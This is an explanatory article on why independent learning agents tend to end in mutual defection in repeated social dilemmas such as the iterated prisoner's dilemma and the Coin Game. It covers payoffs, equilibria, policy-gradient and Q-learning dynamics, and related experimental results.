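# Why agents that learn at the same time find cooperation hard, and what self-play, meta-learning and pretraining change

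## Repeated games, learners and what cooperation means here

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The game dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). When the same two players play many rounds, the game is called the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). Each player can then base the next move on what the other did before, so a player who gains by defecting in one round may lose more in later rounds. Economists and biologists have long used the IPD to study cooperation among self-interested parties. Machine-learning researchers use it to study what happens when two programs, each with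 its own reward, learn to play against each other.

The central finding of this research is that cooperative equilibria exist in repeated dilemmas, yet independent learners often fail to reach them. A cooperative equilibrium is a pair of strategies that sustains mutual cooperation and in which neither player gains by being the only one to change strategy. An independent learner (or "naive learner") improves its own return and treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Algebra can settle whether a cooperative equilibrium exists, but showing that two agents will reach it takes separate evidence, because the outcome depends on how they learn and where they start.

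### The game and its payoffs

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use the following payoffs per round, which became a standard test case:

| Payoff to the player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | −1 | −3 |
| Player defects | 0 | −2 |

Each of the four payoffs equals −2, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if the player receiving the payoff cooperates. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

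*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. This is the same game with 2 added to every payoff. The shift changes no comparison between strategies, so a score of −1 per round before it is equivalent to a score of 1 after it. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) writes the general form as a cost *c* to the cooperator and a benefit *b* to the other player. Here *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, and the ratio *c*/*b* = 1/2 appears repeatedly below.

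### Why cooperation can be stable

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* points out that the same holds for any known finite number of rounds, because players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Cooperation therefore requires a game with no known last round.

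Researchers model that future with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A payoff one round away counts γ times as much as a payoff now, a payoff two rounds away γ² times, and so on. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, so a payoff of −1 in every round forever adds up to −1/(1 − 0.96) = −25.

A grim-trigger player cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Against this player, permanent cooperation earns a discounted total of −25. Defecting earns 0 once and −2 in every later round, for a discounted total of −48. Cooperation is therefore the better reply, and it remains a best reply for any γ of at least 1/2, so two grim-trigger players are in a cooperative equilibrium.

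Tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, punishes for only one round at a time. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows that it can require more patience than grim trigger. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger needs γ ≥ 1/2 and tit-for-tat needs γ ≥ 2/3. With Foerster's payoffs, Garrido-Merchán's formulas give 1/2 for both. An experiment at γ = 0.4 would therefore find defection because the agents are too impatient, not because of how they learn. Impatience can't explain defection at γ = 0.96, which is well above both thresholds.

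### Strategies with one round of memory

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are both memory-one policies. A memory-one policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In the table, the player's own move comes first, so CD means "I cooperated, the other defected".

| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
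|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extortion (one example) | any | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Limiting players to one round of memory matters little when strategies are fixed. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a memory-one player's long-run payoff against any opponent equals that player's payoff against some memory-one opponent. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) restates this result. The restriction matters more when the other agent is learning, because a longer record of play then contains evidence of how that agent changes.

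Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates after both players made the same move and otherwise defects. It is attractive because it recovers from mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then alternate defections and average −1.5 each per round, whereas two Pavlov players would defect together once and then resume cooperating. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that Pavlov is a strict equilibrium when *b* > 2*c*, but Foerster's game has *b* = 2*c*. With discounting, Pavlov narrowly fails to be an equilibrium in that game, because a permanent defector who meets a Pavlov player earns 0 and −2 in alternate rounds. At γ = 0.96 this is worth about −0.98 per round, slightly better than the −1 from cooperating.

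An extorter makes cooperation the other player's best response while keeping the larger share of the gains. The example in the table plays tit-for-tat, except that it defects a fifth of the time after the other player cooperates, so in the long run it cooperates 0.8 times as often as the other player. If the other player always cooperates, the extorter averages −0.8 per round and the other player −1.4. Mutual defection would give the other player −2, and cooperating any less than always lowers its score. Press and Dyson therefore say that the best response of a player who adapts is to accede. Extortion does not work on another extorter. If two players each enforce a larger surplus over −2 than the other's, the only consistent outcome is that both average −2.

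These strategies are a small sample of what the repeated game allows. Under the folk theorem, which Garrido-Merchán gives in Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 version, nearly every outcome is an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. More exactly, if the players see each other's moves and share a source of random signals, the theorem covers any pair of average payoffs that some mixture of the four outcomes can produce and that gives each player more than the other could hold that player down to. In Foerster's game that minimum is −2, so the equilibria range from just above mutual defection, through mutual cooperation, to splits in which one player gets almost −0.5 and the other barely more than −2. Most of them are unequal, as *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* notes. With so many equilibria possible, saying that "the agents reached an equilibrium"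 conveys almost nothing, as Garrido-Merchán concludes.

A high rate of cooperation is not enough either. Two agents that always cooperate score −1 each, the same as two tit-for-tat agents, but either unconditional cooperator could gain 1 in every round by switching to defection. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) call a strategy a "partner" if it is never the first to defect and it sustains full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. Evaluating a learned policy therefore requires checking both how often it cooperates and what it does when the other agent stops cooperating.

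### How the learners update

Most of the experiments use one of two learning rules. A policy-gradient learner adjusts its policy directly. It works out how its expected return would change if it nudged each of its parameters (in the IPD, the five probabilities) and takes a small step in the direction of improvement. In symbols, with θ¹ and θ² for the two agents' parameters and V¹ for agent 1's expected discounted return, the update is

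θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∂V¹(θ¹, θ²)/∂θ¹,

where δ is the step size. The derivative holds θ² still. In the IPD a researcher can calculate V¹ exactly. In larger games the agent estimates the gradient from sampled play, roughly by making actions more likely when better-than-expected returns followed them.

Wolfe and Plotkin show that when each agent conditions only on the other's last move and cares about its long-run average payoff, the direction of this gradient depends on the other agent's reciprocity, *r*. This is the probability that the other agent cooperates after its partner cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates after its partner defects. An extra unit of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by *c* and brings back *b* times *r*. The gradient therefore points towards cooperation if *r* exceeds *c*/*b*, which is 1/2 in Foerster's game, and towards defection if *r* is below that.

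A Q-learner works with a table of estimates instead. For each situation *s* and action *a* it stores Q(*s*, *a*), its running estimate of the discounted return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After each move it sees a reward *r* and a new situation *s*′, and applies the rule that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, give in this form:

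Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ · max Q(*s*′, *a*′)].

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the maximum is taken over the actions *a*′ available next. Suppose every estimate is −25, the value of permanent cooperation, and α is 0.1. The agent defects against a cooperating partner and receives 0. The bracket equals 0 + 0.96 × (−25) = −24, so the estimate for defecting rises to −24.9 and exceeds the estimate for cooperating. Any retaliation affects this estimate only later, through the estimates for the situation that the defection led to.

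### A moving environment and a choice of equilibria

Neither rule has much trouble in principle against a fixed partner. If the other agent always plays tit-for-tat, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. With Foerster's payoffs and γ = 0.96, constant cooperation is worth −25, compared with about −36.7 for alternating defection and cooperation and −48 for constant defection. Du and colleagues cite the proof that Q-learning converges to the correct values in a fixed, finite environment, given suitable learning rates.

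When two agents learn at the same time, neither has a fixed environment, because each one's data describe a strategy that the other has since changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) treats a single Q-learner as facing a stationary problem at every moment, set by the other's current strategy, but that problem changes from moment to moment. Meulemans and colleagues add that an agent's own actions help determine how its environment changes, because the other agent learns from them. This influence matters a great deal for the remedies. A defection today can teach the other agent to defect next week, but the independent learner's update has no term for that effect.

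The other difficulty is equilibrium selection. Even if learning converges, the folk theorem allows a continuum of equilibria, including mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues call the cooperative equilibria "notoriously hard to converge to" for agents that maximise their own reward. The evidence partly supports this. Foerster and colleagues' independent gradient learners defect with high probability, although γ = 0.96 and one round of memory are ample to sustain cooperation, while some simple Q-learners do learn to cooperate. The discount factor and the policy's memory determine which equilibria are available (an agent with no memory can sustain only mutual defection), so Garrido-Merchán warns that any comparison that changes them along with the learning rule does not isolate the rule's effect.

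### Temptation is different from poor coordination

The word "cooperation" also covers a different problem, in which all agents receive the same reward. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and both score 1 if they match. Neither can gain at the other's expense, but they may still fail because one settles on left and the other on right. Du and colleagues also discuss the difficulty, in such team games, of telling which agent's action earned the shared reward.

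In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Du and colleagues use football to show how individual and team incentives can differ. Players who care only about winning face a coordination problem. If each player gets a bonus for every goal they score, their interests diverge slightly, and a striker may shoot when a pass would be better. If the first player to score an own goal gets a large bribe, each player's incentive directly opposes the team's.

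The distinction limits which fixes count. A designer could remove the temptation to defect by giving both agents the sum of their payoffs, or by letting one central program choose both moves. But separate owners with separate interests may accept neither arrangement. The methods that follow leave each agent with its own reward, and the question is whether cooperation can still arise.

### What it means to learn without the remedies

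In the plain case, two agents with separate parameters start from random policies and play only with each other. They learn once, updating by one of the rules above, and neither models how the other learns. Each remedy changes some part of this setup.

Self-play means training an agent against a copy of itself, so that an improvement on one side soon appears on the other. Two agents that run the same algorithm with separate parameters do not fit this definition, although some papers call that self-play too.

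Opponent shaping means choosing one's own behaviour or updates to steer what the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues' method, for example, changes an agent's update rule so that it anticipates the other agent's next update.

In meta-learning, an agent trains over many complete learning runs, so training shapes how it learns or adapts. In the set-up of Meulemans and colleagues, one training episode for the meta-learning agent spans many episodes of the game, during which the other agent updates its policy several times.

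A training pool is the set of opponents, fixed or learning, that an agent meets during training. In the simplest case, it contains one opponent. Pretraining is any training, on recorded data or against other opponents, that an agent gets before it meets the partner in question. The agent then starts with the pretrained policy instead of a random one.

Researchers can combine these. Meulemans and colleagues, for instance, put meta-learning agents into a pool with naive ones, so any cooperation in their experiments has to be attributed both to how the agents learn and to which agents they play against.

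## How independent policy-gradient learners arrive at mutual defection

Without any of the remedies, two policy-gradient learners usually end up defecting against each other, even at γ = 0.96, where grim trigger and tit-for-tat are both stable. Every update raises an agent's return against its partner's current policy, and a partner with a random policy gives the agent almost no reason to cooperate. Once both agents mostly defect, they hardly ever reach the situations in which they could learn to reciprocate.

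### What one act of cooperation is worth

With Foerster's payoffs, cooperating lowers an agent's immediate payoff by 1, and the agent can make up that loss only through the partner's later moves. Suppose one act of cooperation raises the partner's chance of cooperating next round by *r*, the partner's reciprocity. The partner's cooperation is worth 2, discounted by 0.96, so the expected return is 2 × 0.96 × *r* = 1.92*r*. The agent therefore gains from cooperating only if *r* exceeds 1/1.92, or about 0.52. This threshold is a hand calculation, not a published result, but it is the discounted version of the threshold of 1/2 that Wolfe and Plotkin derive for long-run average payoffs.

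Looking further ahead does not change the answer. If the partner cooperates more next round, the first agent may itself cooperate more in the round after that, which again costs 1 and brings back 1.92*r*, and so on in ever smaller echoes. For two agents that respond only to each other's last move, the echoes add up to

(1.92 *r*₂ − 1) / (1 − 0.92 *r*₁*r*₂),

where *r*₁ is the agent's own reciprocity and *r*₂ is the partner's. The denominator is always positive, so the partner's reciprocity alone decides whether cooperation pays. The agent's own reciprocity makes the gain or loss larger or smaller but can't turn one into the other. An independent learner therefore has no reason to become reciprocal for the sake of influencing what its partner learns.

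Random starting policies rarely exceed the 0.52 threshold. Suppose a researcher draws each agent's probability of cooperating after a cooperation, and its probability of cooperating after a defection, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The first probability minus the second is zero on average. It exceeds 0.52 for about 11% of agents, and for both agents in only about 1.3% of pairs.

One reciprocal agent in a pair is unlikely to be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose agent 2 starts with a reciprocity of 0.7 and agent 1 with zero. Agent 1's gradient points towards cooperation, but agent 2's points towards defection because agent 1 doesn't respond to agent 2's actions. The more agent 1 cooperates, the more often agent 2 plays rounds that follow a cooperation, and its updates lower its chance of cooperating in those rounds. This erodes the reciprocity that made cooperation worthwhile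 for agent 1.

### How the two policies slide together

An agent cooperates with probability *p* after its partner cooperated and *q* after its partner defected, so *r* = *p* − *q*. Tit-for-tat has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so an agent that starts with random probabilities generally has to raise *p* and lower *q* to reach it. In Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas, however, the gradients for *p* and *q* share the factor *br*₂ − *c*, and their other factors are all positive. Each update therefore raises both probabilities or lowers both, and never moves directly toward tit-for-tat.

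The two probabilities can still move at different speeds, because *p* matters only after the partner cooperates and *q* only after it defects. As defection spreads, *q* falls faster than *p*, so reciprocity rises as a by-product, but it may not rise far enough before cooperation disappears.

Suppose two learners start with identical policies. Dividing Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient for *p* by their gradient for *q* gives *q*/(1 − *p*), which implies that (1 − *p*)² + *q*² stays constant during learning if the steps are small. On a graph of *p* against *q*, the pair therefore moves along a circle centred on tit-for-tat and gets no closer to it. If both agents start at *p* = *q* = 0.5, the constant is 0.5, so when *q* reaches 0, *p* has fallen to 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29. Reciprocity, *p* − *q*, has risen from 0 to only 0.29, below the 0.5 required when there is no discounting. From then on neither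 agent cooperates after a defection, so play settles into mutual defection and *p* stops changing. Identical pairs that start within a distance of 0.5 from tit-for-tat on the same graph avoid this outcome.

The memory-one policies in Foerster's experiments have five probabilities instead of two, but the signal fades in the same way. The gradient for each probability is the discounted number of times its situation comes up, multiplied by the net gain from cooperating there. At γ = 0.96, the rounds after the first have a total weight of 24. If both agents cooperate half the time in every situation, each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round gets a weight of 6. Since neither agent responds to the other, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 each time. The gradient is therefore −1 for the first-round probability and −6 for each of the other four, so all five fall.

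Now suppose both agents cooperate only 1% of the time in every situation. The situation after mutual defection has a weight of about 23.5, and the one after mutual cooperation has a weight of 0.0024. The probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation must be 1 for both tit-for-tat and grim trigger. It is still falling, and it now changes about ten thousand times more slowly than the probability of cooperating after mutual defection.

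*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies a population of the simplest agents, which have a single probability of cooperating regardless of what their partner did. It proves that if agents always stay with the same partner, or always switch to a new one, the average dynamics lead to pure defection from any starting distribution. These agents have zero reciprocity by construction, so the result fits the threshold. Learning also slows as agents approach pure defection. The rate of change is proportional to *x*²(1 − *x*)², where *x* is the probability of cooperating, so for the same payoff difference an agent at 1% changes its policy over 600 times more slowly than one at 50%.

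Russell and colleagues can reverse the drift towards defection by letting agents' behaviour determine whether they keep their partners. Under a rule called out-for-tat, a pair stays together only if both cooperated. Cooperating then helps an agent keep a cooperative partner, which rewards cooperation as reciprocity does in a fixed pair. The rule can't help two agents who have only each other to play against. In two-round games, the gain outweighs the cost if *b* times the variance of the population's cooperation rates exceeds 2*c*. That variance cannot exceed 1/4, so *b* must exceed 8*c*. Foerster's payoffs don't meet this condition, though longer games relax it. Even when the condition holds at the start, the population becomes more cooperative but doesn't reach full cooperation.

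### The experiment behind the standard result

Foerster and colleagues tested independent learners mainly as a baseline for their own method, and the baseline became a standard reference point. They ran it in two forms. In one, each agent has the exact gradient of its return, which is possible because the memory-one game has a closed formula:

V¹ = **p**₀ᵀ (I − γP)⁻¹ **r**¹.

Here **p**₀ lists the probabilities of the four first-round outcomes, P gives the probabilities of moving from one outcome to the next, I is the identity matrix, and **r**¹ lists agent 1's payoffs (−1, −3, 0, −2). With this formula, an agent can compute exactly how each of its five probabilities affects its return against the partner's current policy. In the other form, the agents estimate the gradient from batches of 4,000 sampled games.

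Over 50 training runs, the average reward per round was −1.98 with both exact and sampled gradients, where permanent mutual defection gives −2 and mutual cooperation −1. Exact gradients remove sampling noise, poor exploration and any difficulty in telling which move led to which payoff, so none of these caused the defection. The agents defected because it was the better reply to the partners they had.

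The table in the same results gives the probability of the agents "playing TFT" (tit-for-tat) as 20.8% with exact gradients and 20.0% with sampled ones. This can't mean that a fifth of the runs ended in cooperation, because the average reward would then be about −1.8. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.14 with exact gradients, which is what one cooperating run among 49 defecting ones would produce. With sampled gradients it rounds to 0.00, which rules out even one fully cooperative run. The column may measure a looser resemblance to tit-for-tat. A permanent defector makes the same move as a tit-for-tat player in two of the five situations, so it could score above zero on such a measure without ever cooperating.

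### How far the result extends

Fifty runs is a small sample, and gradient ascent is only one way to improve a policy. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2021) reports a much larger test of a simpler learner. Each agent tries a slightly altered version of its memory-one strategy and keeps it only if its own payoff improves against the partner's current strategy. The researchers drew 100,000 pairs of random starting strategies, with the same cost of 1 and benefit of 2, and let each pair learn until neither agent had accepted a change for 10,000 steps. About 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation, a smaller share settled into taking turns, and the great majority defected. Pairs that started out always defecting kept defecting at every ratio of benefit to cost the researchers tried. Mutual defection therefore doesn't depend on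 using gradients, though agents that start with random strategies sometimes avoid it.

McAvoy and colleagues also changed one learner and left the other selfish. The altered learner tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two agents are doing about equally well, and to shrink the gap between them otherwise. Most pairs then cooperated, even when they started from mutual defection. The altered learner at first loses some reward by cooperating now and then. Once it cooperates conditionally, cooperation becomes the selfish agent's best response, and the selfish agent learns it by its usual rule. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the selfish agent needed only a different partner to learn cooperation. It does not solve the problem for two self-interested agents, since the altered learner no longer maximises its own reward.

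A large population can supply such partners without changing anyone's goals. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, each of 2,500 agents plays everyone in the population and follows the gradient of its average payoff. If all the agents have the same learning rate, they end up always defecting. If the rates vary widely (from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average), the population reaches generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that nearly always cooperates after the other player cooperates and, at these payoffs, cooperates about half the time after the other player defects.

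Agents in both populations first become unwilling to cooperate after a defection. In the varied population, some slow learners that started out highly reciprocal have barely changed by the time everyone else is unforgiving. An agent whose update averages over the whole population can then gain more from cooperating with these reciprocators than it loses to the defectors. When it does, its gradient makes it more reciprocal too, which strengthens the incentive for everyone else to reciprocate.

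Small random disturbances to the updates have a similar effect in a large population with equal learning rates. An isolated pair with the same kind of noise still converges to mutual defection, which agrees with Foerster's sampled-gradient result. With 10 agents the outcome varied from run to run, while with 1,000 the payoffs and the spread of learning rates almost fully determined it. The finding that selfish gradient learners defect therefore applies to pairs and uniform groups, but not to every population.

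### Recent tests with larger models

The agents in Foerster's experiment had five parameters each and no prior experience, whereas large language models start with often cooperative habits learned from human text. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) asked whether these habits keep the models from learning to defect. They trained several open models with a policy-gradient method that compares each game's return with the average of similar games. They removed every mention of the prisoner's dilemma from their version of the IPD and labelled the moves A and B, so that the models could not simply recall the right answer.

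The experiments also included two bargaining games. In one, the players divide hats, books and balls, and each type of item is worth either 10 or 1 to each player. If the requests for an item exceed the supply, the players receive shares in proportion to what they asked for. Suppose, in a simplified version, there is one hat, worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and one book with the values reversed. If each asks only for the item they value more, both get 10. If both ask for everything, each gets half of both items, worth 5.5 in total. If Ann alone asks for everything, she gets 10.5 and Bob gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which asking for everything amounts to defection.

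In all three games, training drove the models' average rewards to the level of greedy play. The threshold suggests why starting with cooperative models offers little protection. A model that cooperates whatever its partner does has zero reciprocity, just like one that always defects, so the partner's gradient pushes it towards greedy play. Cooperation would help only if it depended on what the partner does.

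Piche and colleagues describe their basic training as self-play, with the current model on both sides. Their experiment therefore shows how the learning rule affects a model playing against itself, and is not a clean replication with independent learners. In a 2026 experiment, agents built on sequence models and trained only against each other also defected.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) separates the agents more cleanly, giving each its own networks and sharing nothing between them. The agents learn by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. In the game Escape Room, an agent that pulls a lever receives a reward of −1. If at least half the agents pull it in the same step, a door opens and every agent standing at the door receives 10. With five agents, three could pull while two wait at the door, for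 a total reward of 17, and they could take turns. Agents that each maximise only their own reward earn 0, because pulling the lever benefits only other agents.

This failure comes from both the temptation to defect and a coordination problem that the two-player iterated prisoner's dilemma lacks. An agent that pulls alone loses 1 and helps nobody, so the agents can't discover the benefit of pulling until three of them happen to pull at once.

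### The Coin Game

An agent can cooperate in the IPD with a single move, but in most realistic settings it has to learn a whole course of behaviour. Besides being tempted to defect, it can then fail to cooperate because of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many earlier actions led to a later reward.

The Coin Game is the usual small test case. In the version that Foerster and colleagues used, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid that holds one coin at a time. Each coin is randomly red or blue, and a new one appears when either agent picks it up. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Cooperating means leaving the other agent's coins alone.

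A rough calculation shows how this resembles the IPD. Suppose two agents who both want a coin are equally likely to reach it first. The average payoffs per coin are then as follows.

| Average payoff to the agent, per coin | Other takes only its own colour | Other takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only its own colour | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Agent takes every coin | 0.75 | 0 |

Restraint lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.25 and raises the other's by 0.75, so *c*/*b* is 1/3, lower than in Foerster's IPD. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives the same values for mutual cooperation and mutual defection but 1.5 for a lone defector. That figure counts one and a half coins per step for the defector, which the one-coin rules do not allow. In both calculations, the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma.

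Foerster's independent learners picked up coins without regard to colour in 10 training runs, which corresponds to mutual defection. Their policies were recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, so in principle they could have remembered who took whose coins and retaliated. But each agent earned a point for every coin it took and lost 2 only when the other agent took one of its coins, and an independent learner treats the other agent's choices as part of the environment.

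The temptation to defect is clearly present here, and the result looks like the IPD result on a larger scale. But credit assignment may also contribute, because even a partner that retaliated would do so many steps later, over a different coin. The experiment can't rule this out. The return in this game has no closed-form expression, so nobody could give the agents exact gradients and see whether they still defected.

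Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the rules have changed. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses two coins, one of each colour, instead of a single coin, on a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around. An agent that leaves its partner's coin alone always has one of its own to fetch, and both agents can collect the same coin at once. Episodes last 16 steps, 15 of which can give rewards, and the paper reports the reward per step over those 15.

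### When the surroundings decide

Before the Coin Game results, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that independent learners in grid worlds do not always learn to defect. Their agents were deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates in ordinary Q-learning with a neural network. These are not policy-gradient learners, but each one also treated the other as part of its environment.

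In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples for 1 point each, and the apples grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit earns no points directly, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less when apples were plentiful or removals were short.

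When apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival, so the peaceful outcomes are not evidence that the agents had learned to reciprocate. Leibo and colleagues tested whether conditions formed a social dilemma by pitting policies trained in peaceful conditions against policies trained in aggressive ones and tabulating the payoffs. Most of the conditions in Gathering that formed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, but some conditions were not dilemmas.

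The other game, Wolfpack, has two wolves hunting one prey. When either wolf catches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the set distance was greater. Depending on those settings, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma or one of two milder dilemmas. One of the milder dilemmas is the stag hunt, in which an agent has no reason to exploit a cooperative partner and defects only for fear that the partner will defect.

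Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by which behavior is harder to learn in each game. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. What looks like a willingness to cooperate may therefore be partly an inability to defect. The payoffs alone would not show this, since both games can reduce to the same prisoner's dilemma.

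In both games, more patient agents, meaning those with a higher discount factor, also defected more readily. Patience supports cooperation in the IPD because the punishment for defecting comes later, but in Gathering the reward for aggression comes later, as apples collected while the rival is away, and a patient agent values those apples more. The networks were also feedforward, so they responded only to the current view and kept no memory of earlier steps. The agents could not retaliate for something no longer on their screen, so they mostly could not use the strategies that make patience useful in the IPD.

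### Hidden gifts

Agents can fail to help each other even when they lose nothing by helping. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) describes a grid world in which two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn a further 1 when both doors are open. To earn that further reward, the agent that uses the key first has to drop it for the other. It gains nothing by keeping the key, since it has no more doors to open, and dropping it can only raise its own reward.

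Agents struggle to learn to leave the key for a partner because the gift is hidden. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether another agent left it there or it was there from the start. The agent that dropped the key gets its share of the joint reward many steps later, and only if its partner has found the key and knows how to use it. Early in training the partner usually doesn't know how, so dropping the key looks useless.

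Every algorithm that Malenfant and Richards tried led to joint success less often than random movement did. This included several methods designed specifically for teams, some of which learned to drop the key less often than random agents did. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. But when each agent also received its own previous action as an input, plain policy-gradient agents learned to open both doors far more often than random ones, although their success varied widely. With that input, an agent's recurrent network can connect the joint reward to the agent having dropped the key earlier.

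The failing and succeeding agents had the same incentives, so credit assignment was probably the obstacle. Foerster's exact-gradient experiment removes the credit assignment problem but keeps the temptation to defect, and the agents still defect. Giving these agents their own last move as an input would change nothing, because a memory-one policy already includes it.

Malenfant and Richards do not establish why the PPO agents they tested with the extra input still failed, while the simpler policy-gradient agents succeeded. They suspect that PPO's limit on the size of updates may work badly when the reward depends on a changing partner. If they are right, the details of the optimiser can also prevent cooperation, even when agents have nothing to gain by defecting and have the information they need.

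## When independent Q-learners cooperate

Some pairs of independent Q-learners settle into lasting cooperation, while Foerster's gradient learners nearly always defected. An exact gradient reflects what defecting would earn against the partner's current policy. A Q-learner relies on a stored estimate of that payoff, which may date from when the partner behaved differently, and it can correct the estimate only by defecting again.

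Two Q-learners can cooperate because each has learned that its partner retaliates, or because each has an outdated, low estimate of what defecting would earn. Their average payoffs may be the same in both cases, but only retaliation can make cooperation an equilibrium.

### Early experiments

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested Q-learners against a fixed tit-for-tat player and against each other. Every learner came to play optimally against tit-for-tat. Playing against another learner was harder, because the partner's behaviour kept changing and it had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation.

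The learners differed in how many past rounds they used, how long they kept exploring, and whether they stored their estimates in a table or a recurrent neural network. The table-based learners did better, even though a recurrent network can in principle retain information from any earlier round. Longer histories and longer exploration also helped.

Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning*, report that agents without memory always learned to defect. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium for such agents, so the result is little evidence of how agents that can retaliate would behave. Later authors have cited the paper as evidence of defection, which is accurate only for this part of it.

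### Cooperation without memory

Even memoryless Q-learners sometimes cooperate, which seems to contradict a standard argument. According to that argument, once learning has converged, each agent faces a partner that no longer changes. Q-learning finds the best response to such a partner, so the two agents must be in a Nash equilibrium, which here means mutual defection.

Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires an agent to keep trying every action in an environment whose rules stay fixed. A partner that is still learning breaks the second condition, because its behavior changes in response to what the agent tries. If the agent defects against a cooperator, the cooperator updates its estimates and may stop cooperating before the agent has learned what steady defection against a cooperator would earn.

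In one example, the payoffs are *T* = 5 for a lone defector, *R* = 4 for mutual cooperation, *P* = 1 for mutual defection and *S* = 0 for a lone cooperator. Each agent keeps an estimate for each move and has a learning rate of 1, so each estimate equals the last payoff from that move. After repeated mutual defection, both agents value defecting at 1 and cooperating at 0. An agent that cooperates alone gets 0, which leaves its estimates unchanged. But if both happen to cooperate in the same round, each receives 4 and continues to cooperate. Their estimates for defecting stay at 1, although defecting against a cooperator would yield 5. When one of them tries it, the pair soon returns to mutual defection.

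Which state lasts longer depends on how the agents explore. Under ε-greedy exploration, an agent picks a random move with a small fixed probability ε, however bad that move looks. Leaving mutual defection requires both agents to explore at once, while leaving cooperation requires only one, so defection lasts longer when ε is small. Under Boltzmann exploration (also called logit or softmax), an agent tries a move less often the worse it looks, by a factor of about exp(−gap/τ). The gap is the difference between the agent's estimates for the two moves, and the temperature τ sets how much the agent explores. Leaving defection requires both agents to try a move that looks worse by 1 in the same round, while leaving cooperation requires one agent to try a move that looks worse by 3. At τ = 0.25, the pair defects for about 3,000 rounds at a time and cooperates for about 80,000.

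Waltman and Kaymak proved the general version for a learning rate of 1 and exploration close to zero. With Boltzmann exploration, the agents converge to cooperation if *R* − *P* exceeds 2(*P* − *S*), and to defection if it is smaller. The result largely held in experiments that relaxed these assumptions.

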